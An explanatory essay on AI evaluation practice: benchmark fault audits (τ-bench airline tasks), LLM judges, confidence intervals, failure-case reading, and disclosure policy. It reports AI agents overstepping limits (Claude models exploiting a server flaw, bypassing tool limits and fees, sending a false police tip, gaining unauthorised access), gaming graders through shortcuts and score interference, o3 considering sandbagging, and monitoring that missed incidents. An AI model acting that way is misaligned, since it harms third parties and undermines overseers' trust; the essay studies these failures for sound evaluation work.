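A critic can fairly object that anyone can find ten embarrassing transcripts among thousands. Random sampling addresses this objection, whether researchers are counting model failures or faulty test items. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check Icelandic benchmarks for faulty items. The researchers drew a random tenth of the items in each of 12 benchmarks, up to 250 items. Three annotators labelled every sampled item as valid, flawed or severely flawed, and the paper reports each share with an interval. The researchers also left out two datasets that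 some of them had helped to create.

Random sampling guards against cherry-picking, but annotators can still disagree about what counts as a flaw. Agreement between the three annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.22 to 0.74 across benchmarks. On the benchmark with the lowest value, they agreed that no sampled item was valid and disagreed only about how bad the items were.

Two teams can also reach nearly the same total with different cases. Kirgis and colleagues looked for faulty tasks among the 50 in the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and later learned that a team at Amazon had already done so. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 tasks and the Amazon team 24, but only 20 were the same. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, a kappa of 0.64. GPT-5, given a written rubric, flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues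 had found by hand, so it would have been useful as a first filter but unreliable for the count.

Who judges a conversation can matter more than how a failure is defined. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) counted a conversation as a failure only if the user's own note or rating showed that the goal wasn't met. By this standard, 45 of 194 ChatGPT conversations submitted by students (23%) were failures. The students chose which conversations to submit, so this isn't the failure rate of their everyday use. Eleven of the 45 were categorized as dissatisfaction with no identifiable cause, and an expert who read only the transcripts might have passed many of those. But users can report only the errors they notice, so the seven conversations categorized as factual errors are probably an undercount.

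An airline, its customers and a safety researcher care about different failures, so neither standard is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues suggest asking the organisations that deploy an agent which failures matter to them. If the evaluator also publishes the failure definitions and labelled transcripts, restricting access where privacy requires it, a reader who rejects one category can remove its cases and recount.

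## What failure cases have shown that scores did not

Kirgis and colleagues found that 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks had faults that could fail an agent even when it had done its job properly. When the researchers left those tasks out, the average score of 13 leading models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Because the search began with tasks that almost no model solved, this rise is weaker evidence of faults than checking the tasks by hand.

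### Faults in half of an airline benchmark

In τ-bench, one language model plays a customer and the model under test plays the company's agent. The agent must follow a written policy and can look up and change bookings. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the agent succeeds only if its changes leave the database in the state given in the answer key.

The score in this study, pass^5, is the share of tasks that an agent solves on all five attempts. If a task has more than five runs, the evaluator calculates the chance that five runs picked at random are all successes. With eight successes in ten runs, that chance is 56/252, or 22%.

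Pass^5 penalises inconsistency, because an agent that fails one of its five attempts at a task gets no credit for that task. An agent that always solves 40 of the 50 tasks and never solves the other ten has a pass^5 of 80%. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt has the same average accuracy, but its pass^5 is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The search for faults had three stages:

1. The researchers looked for tasks with a success rate below 5% across all agents, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed more often than the weaker ones.
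2. Two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the instructions, the transcript, the agent's final submission and the expected answer, but not the grader's verdict. They decided whether the run should have passed.
3. The researchers checked each task by hand.

| Type of fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key expects a cancellation that the policy forbids |
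| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The simulated customer cancels a booking instead of asking for a certificate |
| The database, a tool or the grader is wrong | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

An agent can pass a task of the first type only by breaking its own policy, so a model that follows rules more faithfully will do worse on such tasks.

### What the doubling proves

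The full benchmark's average lies midway between the averages of its two halves. If the sound half averages 40.0% and the whole averages 20.8%, the faulty half must average about 1.6%. Removing any 25 tasks with a score that low would roughly double the average, even if the tasks were sound but hard, so the doubling isn't evidence of faults.

The manual checks are useful evidence because a reader can compare each answer key with the policy. The pattern among stronger models is also useful, since capable agents should do better than weak ones on a task that is merely hard.

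The list by Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon provides some independent support for this one. The two lists share 20 tasks, whereas unrelated lists of the same lengths would share 12 on average. If the Amazon team also concentrated on low-scoring tasks, that would explain part of the overlap. Even if only the 20 shared tasks are counted as faulty, the average on the other 30 is still 33% to 35%, so most of the increase remains.

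The 40.0% has other weaknesses as an estimate of the models' ability. The written procedure for the LLM judges applied only to failed runs, so it could not find tasks that accept wrong answers. Correcting such tasks would lower the score. The figure also doesn't show how the models would do on repaired versions of the 25 faulty tasks, which could be harder or easier than the rest. Kirgis and colleagues say the original score underrated the models by nearly half, which assumes that the repaired tasks would be about as hard as the others.

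Deleting tasks also makes the results of a small benchmark less precise. A model that passes 10 of 25 tasks has a 95% Wilson interval from 23% to 59%. Repairing the faulty tasks and running them again would take more work but would avoid this loss.

Faulty tasks can distort other measures too. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission by researchers at Princeton University, describes tests of how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. An agent that solves a task with high stated confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers excluded tasks with known grading errors, stated confidence predicted success better for almost every agent.

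### Similar scores, different failures

In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues used an LLM judge to find the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, two older models, had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

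The score doesn't show this difference, which would matter to an airline, because an improper refund and an unfinished booking change both count as zero. Real customers may also push harder than the simulated ones, many of whom never ask for an exception, so the more easily persuaded model could do much worse in use than in the test.

The precision of the fourfold ratio depends on how many runs ended in a violation. Each model ran 13 tasks five times, for a total of 65 runs. If 3 runs ended in a violation for one model and 12 for the other, the 95% interval for the ratio would be about 1.2 to 13.5. With 10 and 40 such runs, it would be 2.2 to 7.3. Both intervals are too narrow because they treat runs of the same task as independent.

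The Princeton researchers had a language model check τ-bench transcripts against a list of rules, quote its evidence and rate the severity of each violation. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. A company that knew this could require a person to approve refunds, but a success rate alone would give it no reason to do so.

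### Scores that were too low or too high

Grading bugs have lowered the scores of several leading models. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug in HCAST, a collection of software tasks from the evaluation group METR, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numeric answers, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. If that figure is in percentage points, the grading error explains about a third of this model's rise from 42% to 95%, and the change of scaffold and other fixes would account for the rest.

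METR has since revised the wider set of tasks it uses to measure how long a task AI agents can complete. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), a January 2026 update, reports that METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, together almost a third of the original set. Most of the changes dealt with confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to pass by a shortcut, or scoring errors.

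The fault can also lie in the software around the model. Kirgis and colleagues mention that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. An agent without a package it needs fails in the same way on every run, so repeating the evaluation would have produced another low score.

Shortcuts inflate scores. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents looked up published answers, returned fixed results instead of solving the problem, or interfered with the scoring.

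It is hard to tell how much a shortcut inflates a score, because nobody knows whether the agent would have solved the task without it, but an evaluator can still give limits. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and transcripts show that 8 of the passes used a shortcut, its score without shortcuts would be between 52%, if it had failed all eight, and 60%, if it had solved them all.

### Passing code that maintainers would reject

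A solution can pass its tests without any trick and still be unusable. METR (2026) studied how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports, by asking the projects' maintainers to review code written by AI agents. According to the technology news site The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests.

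Maintainers are also inconsistent and might reject a good contribution, so METR had them review human-written code as a baseline. If they approved 80% of the human contributions and 40% of the agents' passing ones, the agents' rate relative to the human baseline would be 40/80, or 50%. METR's estimate of roughly half already includes an adjustment of this kind.

The reasons for rejection matter more than the total. A summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to fix the original problem. The benchmark was not designed to measure code quality. But when code fails to fix the original problem, the tests have passed a wrong answer, so the score is too high even by the benchmark's own standard. The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors of this kind.

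METR doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. A human developer would receive comments and revise the code, while the agents had only one attempt. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. The study is still a good reason not to assume that an agent scoring 60% can resolve 60% of a project's problems unaided.

### A false tip to the police

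Some failures are so rare that they hardly affect an average, but so serious that even one is unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several such failures on real websites. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

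In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about a case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The website did not describe the perpetrator.

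A grader that checked only whether the form went through would have passed this run. Even if a grader had failed it, one failure in 10,000 runs would lower the average by only 0.01 percentage points.

The transcript and instructions also suggest a cause. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or use accounts, give personal details or send anything destructive. Nothing in the instructions ruled out submitting a form. An evaluator could test this explanation by adding a rule against submitting forms and rerunning the task on an offline copy of the page. Anthropic attributes most of the reported behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That fits the cases involving fees and tokens better than it fits the tip, where Claude apparently had no restriction to work around.

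Anthropic considers the impact of the cases minimal. The police website marked the model's tip as spam, and investigators never received it. But Fortune reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and the department called the delay "unacceptable". A severity rating depends on who assigns it, so a report should describe the harm as well as rate it.

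Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also said it was changing its training. The cases were enough to justify those steps, even without an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs.

### Would better benchmarks be enough?

Many of these cases involve a faulty task or grader, so building benchmarks more carefully helps, but it may not remove the need to read transcripts. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of the items in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, far below the share in τ-bench's airline section. But the merge study found many functional errors in code that had passed this benchmark's tests, so even when few items are flawed, a pass doesn't guarantee that the code works.

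Benchmark builders also need transcripts to find flaws in their tasks. *τ-bench* (2024) reports that its team read 40 failed runs from the retail section before publication, traced four to typos or ambiguity in the customer's instructions, and corrected the instructions. Other researchers later found faults in half of the airline tasks. Dong and colleagues found that OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, includes a task that no agent can complete in the released version.

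Flaws in a benchmark matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the tasks are impossible to pass. Those tasks make up a tenth of the failures of a model that scores 50%, and half the failures of a model that scores 90%. They also become easier to find, because a reader has fewer genuine failures to get through. In a post on flawed coding benchmarks, OpenAI likewise says that such flaws are easier to detect than they were a short time ago.

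Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfect benchmark's scores wouldn't need checking against transcripts, but they doubt that anyone can build one for long, open-ended tasks, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. They seem right, though that doesn't mean every user of a benchmark has to repeat the analysis. The paper proposes a public register of known problems for each benchmark, which would let evaluators concentrate on behavior that earlier models didn't show.

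### Do only outcomes matter?

An agent that succeeds in an unexpected way has still succeeded, and a customer may not care how it did so. On this view, a shortcut is a sign of ability, and evaluators who worry about persuasion or dangerous actions should test for them separately.

The first part of the argument holds when the shortcut will also be available in deployment. A research assistant that finds a published answer online has done its job. But the same run is poor evidence that the assistant can answer a question nobody has answered before, which is usually what the benchmark's makers wanted to know. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a difference between deployment and evaluation, which has to predict whether the system would still succeed in a different setting.

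Separate tests are a good idea for failures that evaluators already know about. Persuasion on τ-bench, for example, could easily have its own score. But someone has to notice a failure before anyone can write a test for it, and nobody would have thought to test whether a model invents murder tips.

The police tip was an outcome, though a task score would not normally include it. Much of the disagreement therefore goes away if "outcome" covers everything an agent changes in the world. That definition still leaves out reasoning that changes nothing. Kirgis and colleagues cite an evaluation in which OpenAI's o3, an older model, considered underperforming on purpose and then answered honestly. It gets the same score as a model that never considered underperforming, but a safety evaluator would want to know that o3 did.

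### Can a language model be trusted to read the transcripts?

People can't read every transcript of a large evaluation, so evaluators use language models to search them. These models can make mistakes, as LLM judges do, and so can any model used to check them. A critic might prefer to spend a fixed budget on more tasks or more runs instead.

The airline study gives some evidence of how serious the mistakes are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 of the 50 tasks as faulty, including 24 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues had identified by hand. Four of the other nine were also on the Amazon team's list, so not all nine are clearly mistakes. As a first filter, the model would have missed one of those 25 faulty tasks and saved people from reading about a third of the benchmark.

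A search can also fail because it misses the transcripts that contain the failures. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used an AI agent to find them among roughly 141,000 transcripts. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident. Staff came across that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

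Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, identified the four known incidents again and found no others of similar or greater severity. (The October cases don't contradict this, since Anthropic considers them much less severe.)

Finding four known incidents out of four is a weak test of the search. The Wilson interval for the search's sensitivity runs from 51% to 100%, so the search could miss nearly half of such incidents and still get this result. Claude was also reading transcripts of other Claude models, and it may overlook the same things they do.

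Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one defined behaviour is much easier than carrying out a long task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be useful for reading transcripts. They add that the model has to read each transcript only a few times, which makes the analysis cheaper than running more evaluations. People make the final check by labelling a sample.

Reading failure cases is a better use of a budget than repeating the tasks when the benchmark may be faulty. More runs of the faulty airline tasks would only have given a more precise estimate of a misleading score. But if the benchmark is sound and two models are a point apart, the money is better spent on new tasks.

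## Putting the three parts into one report

An evaluator can fit a confidence interval, a check of the judge and a set of failure cases on one page. The hypothetical example here uses the judge from the earlier calculations, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. An airline wants a language model to draft replies for its customer-service staff, so it tests the model on 1,000 questions about the airline's rules.

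### A one-page report

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether the model should draft replies for staff. The airline wants at least 55% of drafts to be correct. |
| Test | 1,000 questions, a random sample of last year's customer enquiries, with one answer to each |
| Model | Name and version, temperature 0.3, system prompt version 7 |
| Corrected score | 50%, with a 95% interval of 40% to 60% |
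| Judge's raw score | 60% (600 of 1,000) |
| What the interval covers | Accuracy on all enquiries of this kind. It allows for chance in the questions and answers and for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, but not for other prompt wordings or new kinds of enquiry. |
| Judge | Name and version, judge prompt version 3, temperature 0 |
| Judge and people | On 200 answers by two earlier models, the judge accepted 90 of 100 correct answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones (80% agreement, kappa 0.60). Two people agreed with each other on 92% (kappa 0.84). |
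| Failure reading | Two people read 100 of the new model's answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. These were a random 60 of the accepted answers and a random 40 of the rejected ones. Half of the 100 were wrong. |
| Evaluator | The airline's own staff, with no involvement by the model's developer |
| Withheld | All questions except the three below |

The 50 wrong answers fall into these categories:

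| Category | Wrong answers | Estimated share of all answers | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule: applies a rule for another ticket or route | 18 | 12% to 27% | 2 |
| Invented condition: right conclusion, plus a fee or deadline that isn't in the policy | 14 | 9% to 22% | 11 |
| Wrong sum: right rule, wrong date or amount | 9 | 5% to 16% | 1 |
| No answer: sends the customer elsewhere | 6 | 3% to 12% | 1 |
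| Other | 3 | 1% to 8% | 0 |

The named cases are the first one the readers found in each of the two largest categories and the first grading error they found.

| Item | What happened | Judge's verdict | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund-0233 | A customer asks about cancelling a flexible ticket. The model refuses a refund, which is the rule for basic tickets. | Rejected, correctly | High: the customer could lose $380 |
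| baggage-0112 | A customer asks whether a pushchair travels free. The model says yes, with 48 hours' notice. The policy has no such deadline. | Accepted, wrongly | Medium: the customer may leave the pushchair at home |
| delay-0078 | A customer asks what the airline pays for a four-hour delay. The model says $400, unless bad weather caused it. The policy has this exception, but the reference answer leaves it out. | Rejected, wrongly | None: the answer was right |

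The airline already had the 200 labelled answers from earlier models, so it corrected the score with the Rogan-Gladen formula. The failure reading helps check whether the judge's error rates are the same for the new model. The judge accepted 45 of the 50 correct answers and 15 of the 50 wrong ones, the same rates as for the earlier models. This check is weak because, with only 50 wrong answers, the judge's true specificity for the new model could be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

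### What a reader would get wrong without each part

The corrected score of 50% has an interval of 40% to 60%, which includes the required 55%, so the result doesn't justify concluding either that the model passes or that it fails. The airline would conclude that the model clearly passes if the page gave only the judge's raw score, with its usual interval of 57% to 63%, and that it fails if the page gave the corrected score without an interval.

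The judge's version and prompt matter most when someone repeats the test. Suppose the airline tests the same model a year later with an updated judge that accepts only 20% of wrong answers. The raw score falls from 60% to 55%. With 1,000 questions in each test, that looks like a significant decline, and a reader who didn't know the judge had changed would think the model had got worse.

Without the failure categories, the airline might buy a tool for calculating dates and fees. The tool could fix at most the answers with calculation errors, which are about 9% of all answers. Giving the model the rules for the customer's own ticket might help with twice as many.

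The named cases let a reader disagree with the definitions. Someone at the airline might think that an unnecessary 48 hours' notice does no harm and that such an answer is good enough for a draft. Counting all 14 answers with invented conditions as correct would raise the share of correct answers in the reading from 50% to 64%. That change is larger than the interval's half-width, and no confidence interval accounts for the choice of definition.

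### How a failure case can change the score

The pushchair case also reveals a fault in the judge's prompt. The prompt instructs the judge to accept an answer that reaches the same conclusion as the reference and contradicts nothing in it. An invented deadline passes this test because the reference doesn't mention deadlines. Eleven of the judge's 15 wrong acceptances were of this kind.

The airline can repair the judge and recompute the score in four steps:

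1. Add the full policy to the judge's prompt and tell the judge to reject any condition that isn't in it.
2. Run the new version on the 200 labelled answers. The human labels stay valid as long as the people had counted invented conditions as wrong.
3. Run it on all 1,000 test answers.
4. Correct the new raw score with the new error rates, and recompute the interval.

Suppose the new judge accepts 90 of the 100 correct answers and 10 of the 100 wrong ones. The expected raw score is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, ten points below the old judge's. The corrected score is still 50%, but its interval narrows from 40%–60% to about 43.5%–56.5% without any new human labels. This gain in precision came from reading failures, and more runs of the old judge could hardly have achieved it.

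The interval still includes 55%. If the score stayed at 50%, the airline would need about 540 labelled answers instead of 200 to bring the upper limit below its requirement.

An evaluator who edits a judge after seeing the scores could keep editing until the score looks good. Publishing the results from both versions of the judge makes such editing visible. Testing the new prompt on the 200 older answers also helps, because the airline found the fault in a different set of answers.

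### What official guidance recommends

Three public bodies or groups published guidance on evaluations in 2026. In January, the US standards institute, NIST, released a draft called NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary and aimed mainly at technical staff who run evaluations. It covers setting objectives, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and in July an international group of government institutes was still citing the draft version. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February on SP 2400-801, a separate draft about another kind of test.

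ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reports that the January draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* describes the draft in more detail. The draft separates variation in the model's answers from variation in the choice of items, a split that NIST AI 800-3 works out mathematically. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results beside the aggregate, and advises them to qualify their claims. It lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

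The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and how severe the failures were. They argue that frequent harmless failures may be easier to accept than rare catastrophic ones. The severity column on the airline's page is a small example of such reporting. They also want claims to depend on the intended use, since a model that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

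The second document is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. The Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), this is its first guidance document, and its completion coincided with a meeting in Seoul in July. It is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks, and it comes closest to recommending all three parts:

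- Evaluators should report uncertainty, for example as standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals.
- They should validate an LLM judge against human verdicts on a representative sample. They may also use several judges or prediction-powered inference.
- They should read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs, and sort the failures systematically so that they can track patterns across runs.

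The last recommendation is in a chapter on debugging. The Network wants evaluators to use the categories to improve the next version of the test and doesn't ask them to publish the categories. It also tells evaluators to keep full logs, including the judge's, but keeping logs doesn't give readers access to them. The document doesn't cover how to interpret results, test safeguards, or test how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents.

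The Network recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts or settings do so on one part of the data and report results on another, which widens the confidence interval. It suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final test, or 200 to 300 items from a benchmark of 1,000. With 250 items, the ordinary interval for a score of 50% is about ±6 points, compared with ±3 for all 1,000. The separation is still worthwhile because a biased score is worse than an imprecise one, but an evaluator with a large benchmark can tune on far less than 70% to 80% of the items. The Network makes the same point in a footnote, where it calls the percentages a rule of thumb.

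The third document, the Canadian AI Safety Institute post with the 83% example, proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It also recommends that evaluators disclose the judge's prompt and model version, how far people audited its verdicts, and any relationship with the developer. It doesn't recommend reporting failure categories.

The post suggests that spot checks by people can catch and correct a judge's systematic mistakes. Spot checks can correct the answers that people review, but correcting the score requires a random sample and a calculation like the airline's. The post also argues that scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 may not show a real difference because their intervals overlap. That conclusion is right for this pair, even if both models took the same test. In the clearest possible case, the second model solves everything the first does plus four more items, and an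 exact McNemar's test still gives a p-value of 0.125. On a larger benchmark, judging by whether the intervals overlap could hide a real difference.

Neither the Network nor the Canadian institute recommends a minimum number of human labels or a minimum level of agreement, and neither requires the interval to account for the judge's errors. An evaluator could therefore follow most of the advice and still publish a score that is ten points too high, such as 60% with an interval of 57% to 63% and a kappa of 0.60 in a footnote.

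### What evaluators report now

*Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. LLM judges marked at least some answers in 17.1% of the papers, and 81.3% used exact matching at least in part.

These percentages are uncertain. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement after correcting for chance was 0.52. The papers also predate the 2026 guidance, so practice may have improved. The review used GPT-4o mini to screen 2,189 papers for relevance and, to its credit, compared the model's decisions with human labels on 50 of them, which gave an F1 score of 84%.

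The review's checklist for benchmark makers includes three steps for error analysis: describing and counting the common failures, finding out whether they were caused by something other than the skill under test, and discussing any scoring bias this reveals. The delay-0078 case would come under the third step. The review applies its checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K's makers used a large sample and reported the standard deviation over several runs, but they didn't report an error analysis. Other researchers later sorted the errors into types and used these to guide improvements in newer models.

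Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, looked at published scores instead of benchmark papers. They built a public tool that combines results from leaderboards, evaluation software and contributors, and applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. They found large gaps:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Results without at least one setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
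| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Settings given by developers, where an outside party also reported | 0.0% |
| Settings given by outside parties for the same pairs | 16.6% |

The required settings are only the temperature and the limit on output length, plus a few others for agents. A missing temperature makes a test hard to repeat, but the 96.5% isn't an estimate of how many results lack an interval, a judge check or failure cases. Some settings may also be missing because a contributor left them out when copying a score from a developer's report. The comparison between developers and outside parties covers only 180 pairs of model and benchmark.

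When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold ignores sampling variation. On a 30-question competition with a within-item variance of 0.06, as in the earlier example, two evaluators with identical settings would differ by more than five points about 43% of the time. An interval beside each score would help readers tell differences due to sampling variation from real disagreements.

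The tool also shows what a score refers to. For instance, a reported GPT-5 score of 99.4% "on MATH" is actually for one part of MATH-500, a smaller benchmark in the same family. Readers can choose between a technical view and a plain summary, because the policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed had little time to piece together technical details. A one-page report accompanied by the full data could offer the same choice.

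Some government evaluators already label their intervals. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) charts how often models turned a known software vulnerability into a working attack, and the caption identifies the error bars as 95% confidence intervals.

### The cost of labelling and reading

The main resource needed is people's time. If two people each spend three minutes on each of the airline's 200 calibration answers, labeling takes 20 hours in total. Reading another 100 answers and writing notes, at five minutes per answer, takes the two of them about 17 more hours. Agent transcripts are much longer, and at the AgentRx team's rate of 22 minutes each, two people would need 73 hours for 100 transcripts.

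The airline can reuse the calibration labels for every new version of the judge until the airline's rules or the kinds of answer change. It has to repeat at least some of the reading for each model, because a new model can fail in new ways. Scanners like those CAISI uses can shorten the reading.

The Network leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. Having people label a random sample of 100 answers is a good first step, because it contributes to all three parts. In the airline's case, the human labels on those 100 answers give a score of 50% with a Wilson interval of 40% to 60%, the same as the corrected score. They also provide a first estimate of the judge's error rates and 50 failures to sort into categories. An airline without older labels could have produced nearly the same page with 17 hours of work.

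A random sample of 100 answers works less well for a strong model, because if 95% of the model's answers are correct, the sample will contain only about five failures. The evaluator should then read a larger share of the answers the judge rejected than of those it accepted, and weight the counts to correct for the difference.

### What to hold back

A published failure case includes the question and often the correct answer, so it can end up in the training data of later models. If a report publishes three cases out of 1,000, a later model that memorised all three could gain at most 0.3 points. Publishing all 100 answers from the reading could raise a similar model's score by about five points, since the evaluated model got half of those questions wrong.

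The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends withholding a large proportion of the questions and comparing scores on the published and withheld parts. It argues that withholding only a few isn't enough, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar training material. Suppose the airline publishes a random 300 questions and withholds 700. If a later model gets 62% of the published questions right and 50% of the withheld ones, the gap is 12 points, with an interval of about 5 to 19. Contamination is then a likely explanation, and the score on the withheld questions is the one to report.

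In the programme that PYMNTS describes, NIST goes further and hides all the test data, but outsiders then can't look for faulty items. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in half of τ-bench's airline tasks because they could read the tasks and the answer keys. An evaluator who keeps a benchmark secret should therefore give an independent reviewer access to it and publish the share of a random sample that the reviewer found faulty.

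Transcripts from real customers raise a different problem because they contain names, booking numbers and sometimes health details. *Redaction* removes these, but it can also remove evidence. If a refund depends on how long ago the customer booked and every date is blacked out, readers can't tell whether the model was right. Replacing the dates with "30 hours after booking" protects the customer and keeps the information needed to check the model's answer. Rare combinations of details can still identify someone, so a short description is sometimes safer than an excerpt.

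The risk is greatest in tests of dangerous abilities. A transcript of a successful cyberattack, or of a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, is a set of instructions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests deciding what to disclose by audience. For a test of safeguards, an evaluator might divide the material like this:

| Audience | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | Score, interval, judge's error rates, broad failure categories with counts, and an invented example of each |
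| Trusted bodies, such as government institutes | A random sample of real transcripts and their labels, under controlled access |
| The developer | Every confirmed failure, with the steps needed to reproduce it |

An attacker can learn what to try even from a category name like "Agrees when the request is in verse: 40 of 50 attempts", so the public version needs a broader name, such as "change of style".

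An invented, or *synthetic*, example can show what a category means, but it isn't evidence that the failure ever happened. The evaluator should label it as synthetic and ask someone from a trusted body to relabel a random sample of the real cases. If that person confirms 46 of 50 labels, the public can place some trust in the counts without seeing the transcripts.

Secrecy can also hide embarrassing results, and an evaluator who depends on the developer's goodwill may be tempted to withhold an awkward failure case by calling it sensitive. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends openness by default, and a report can support this by listing what the evaluator withheld, how much and why. The confidence interval and the judge's error rates seldom need to be withheld, because they reveal neither the test questions nor a way to misuse the model.
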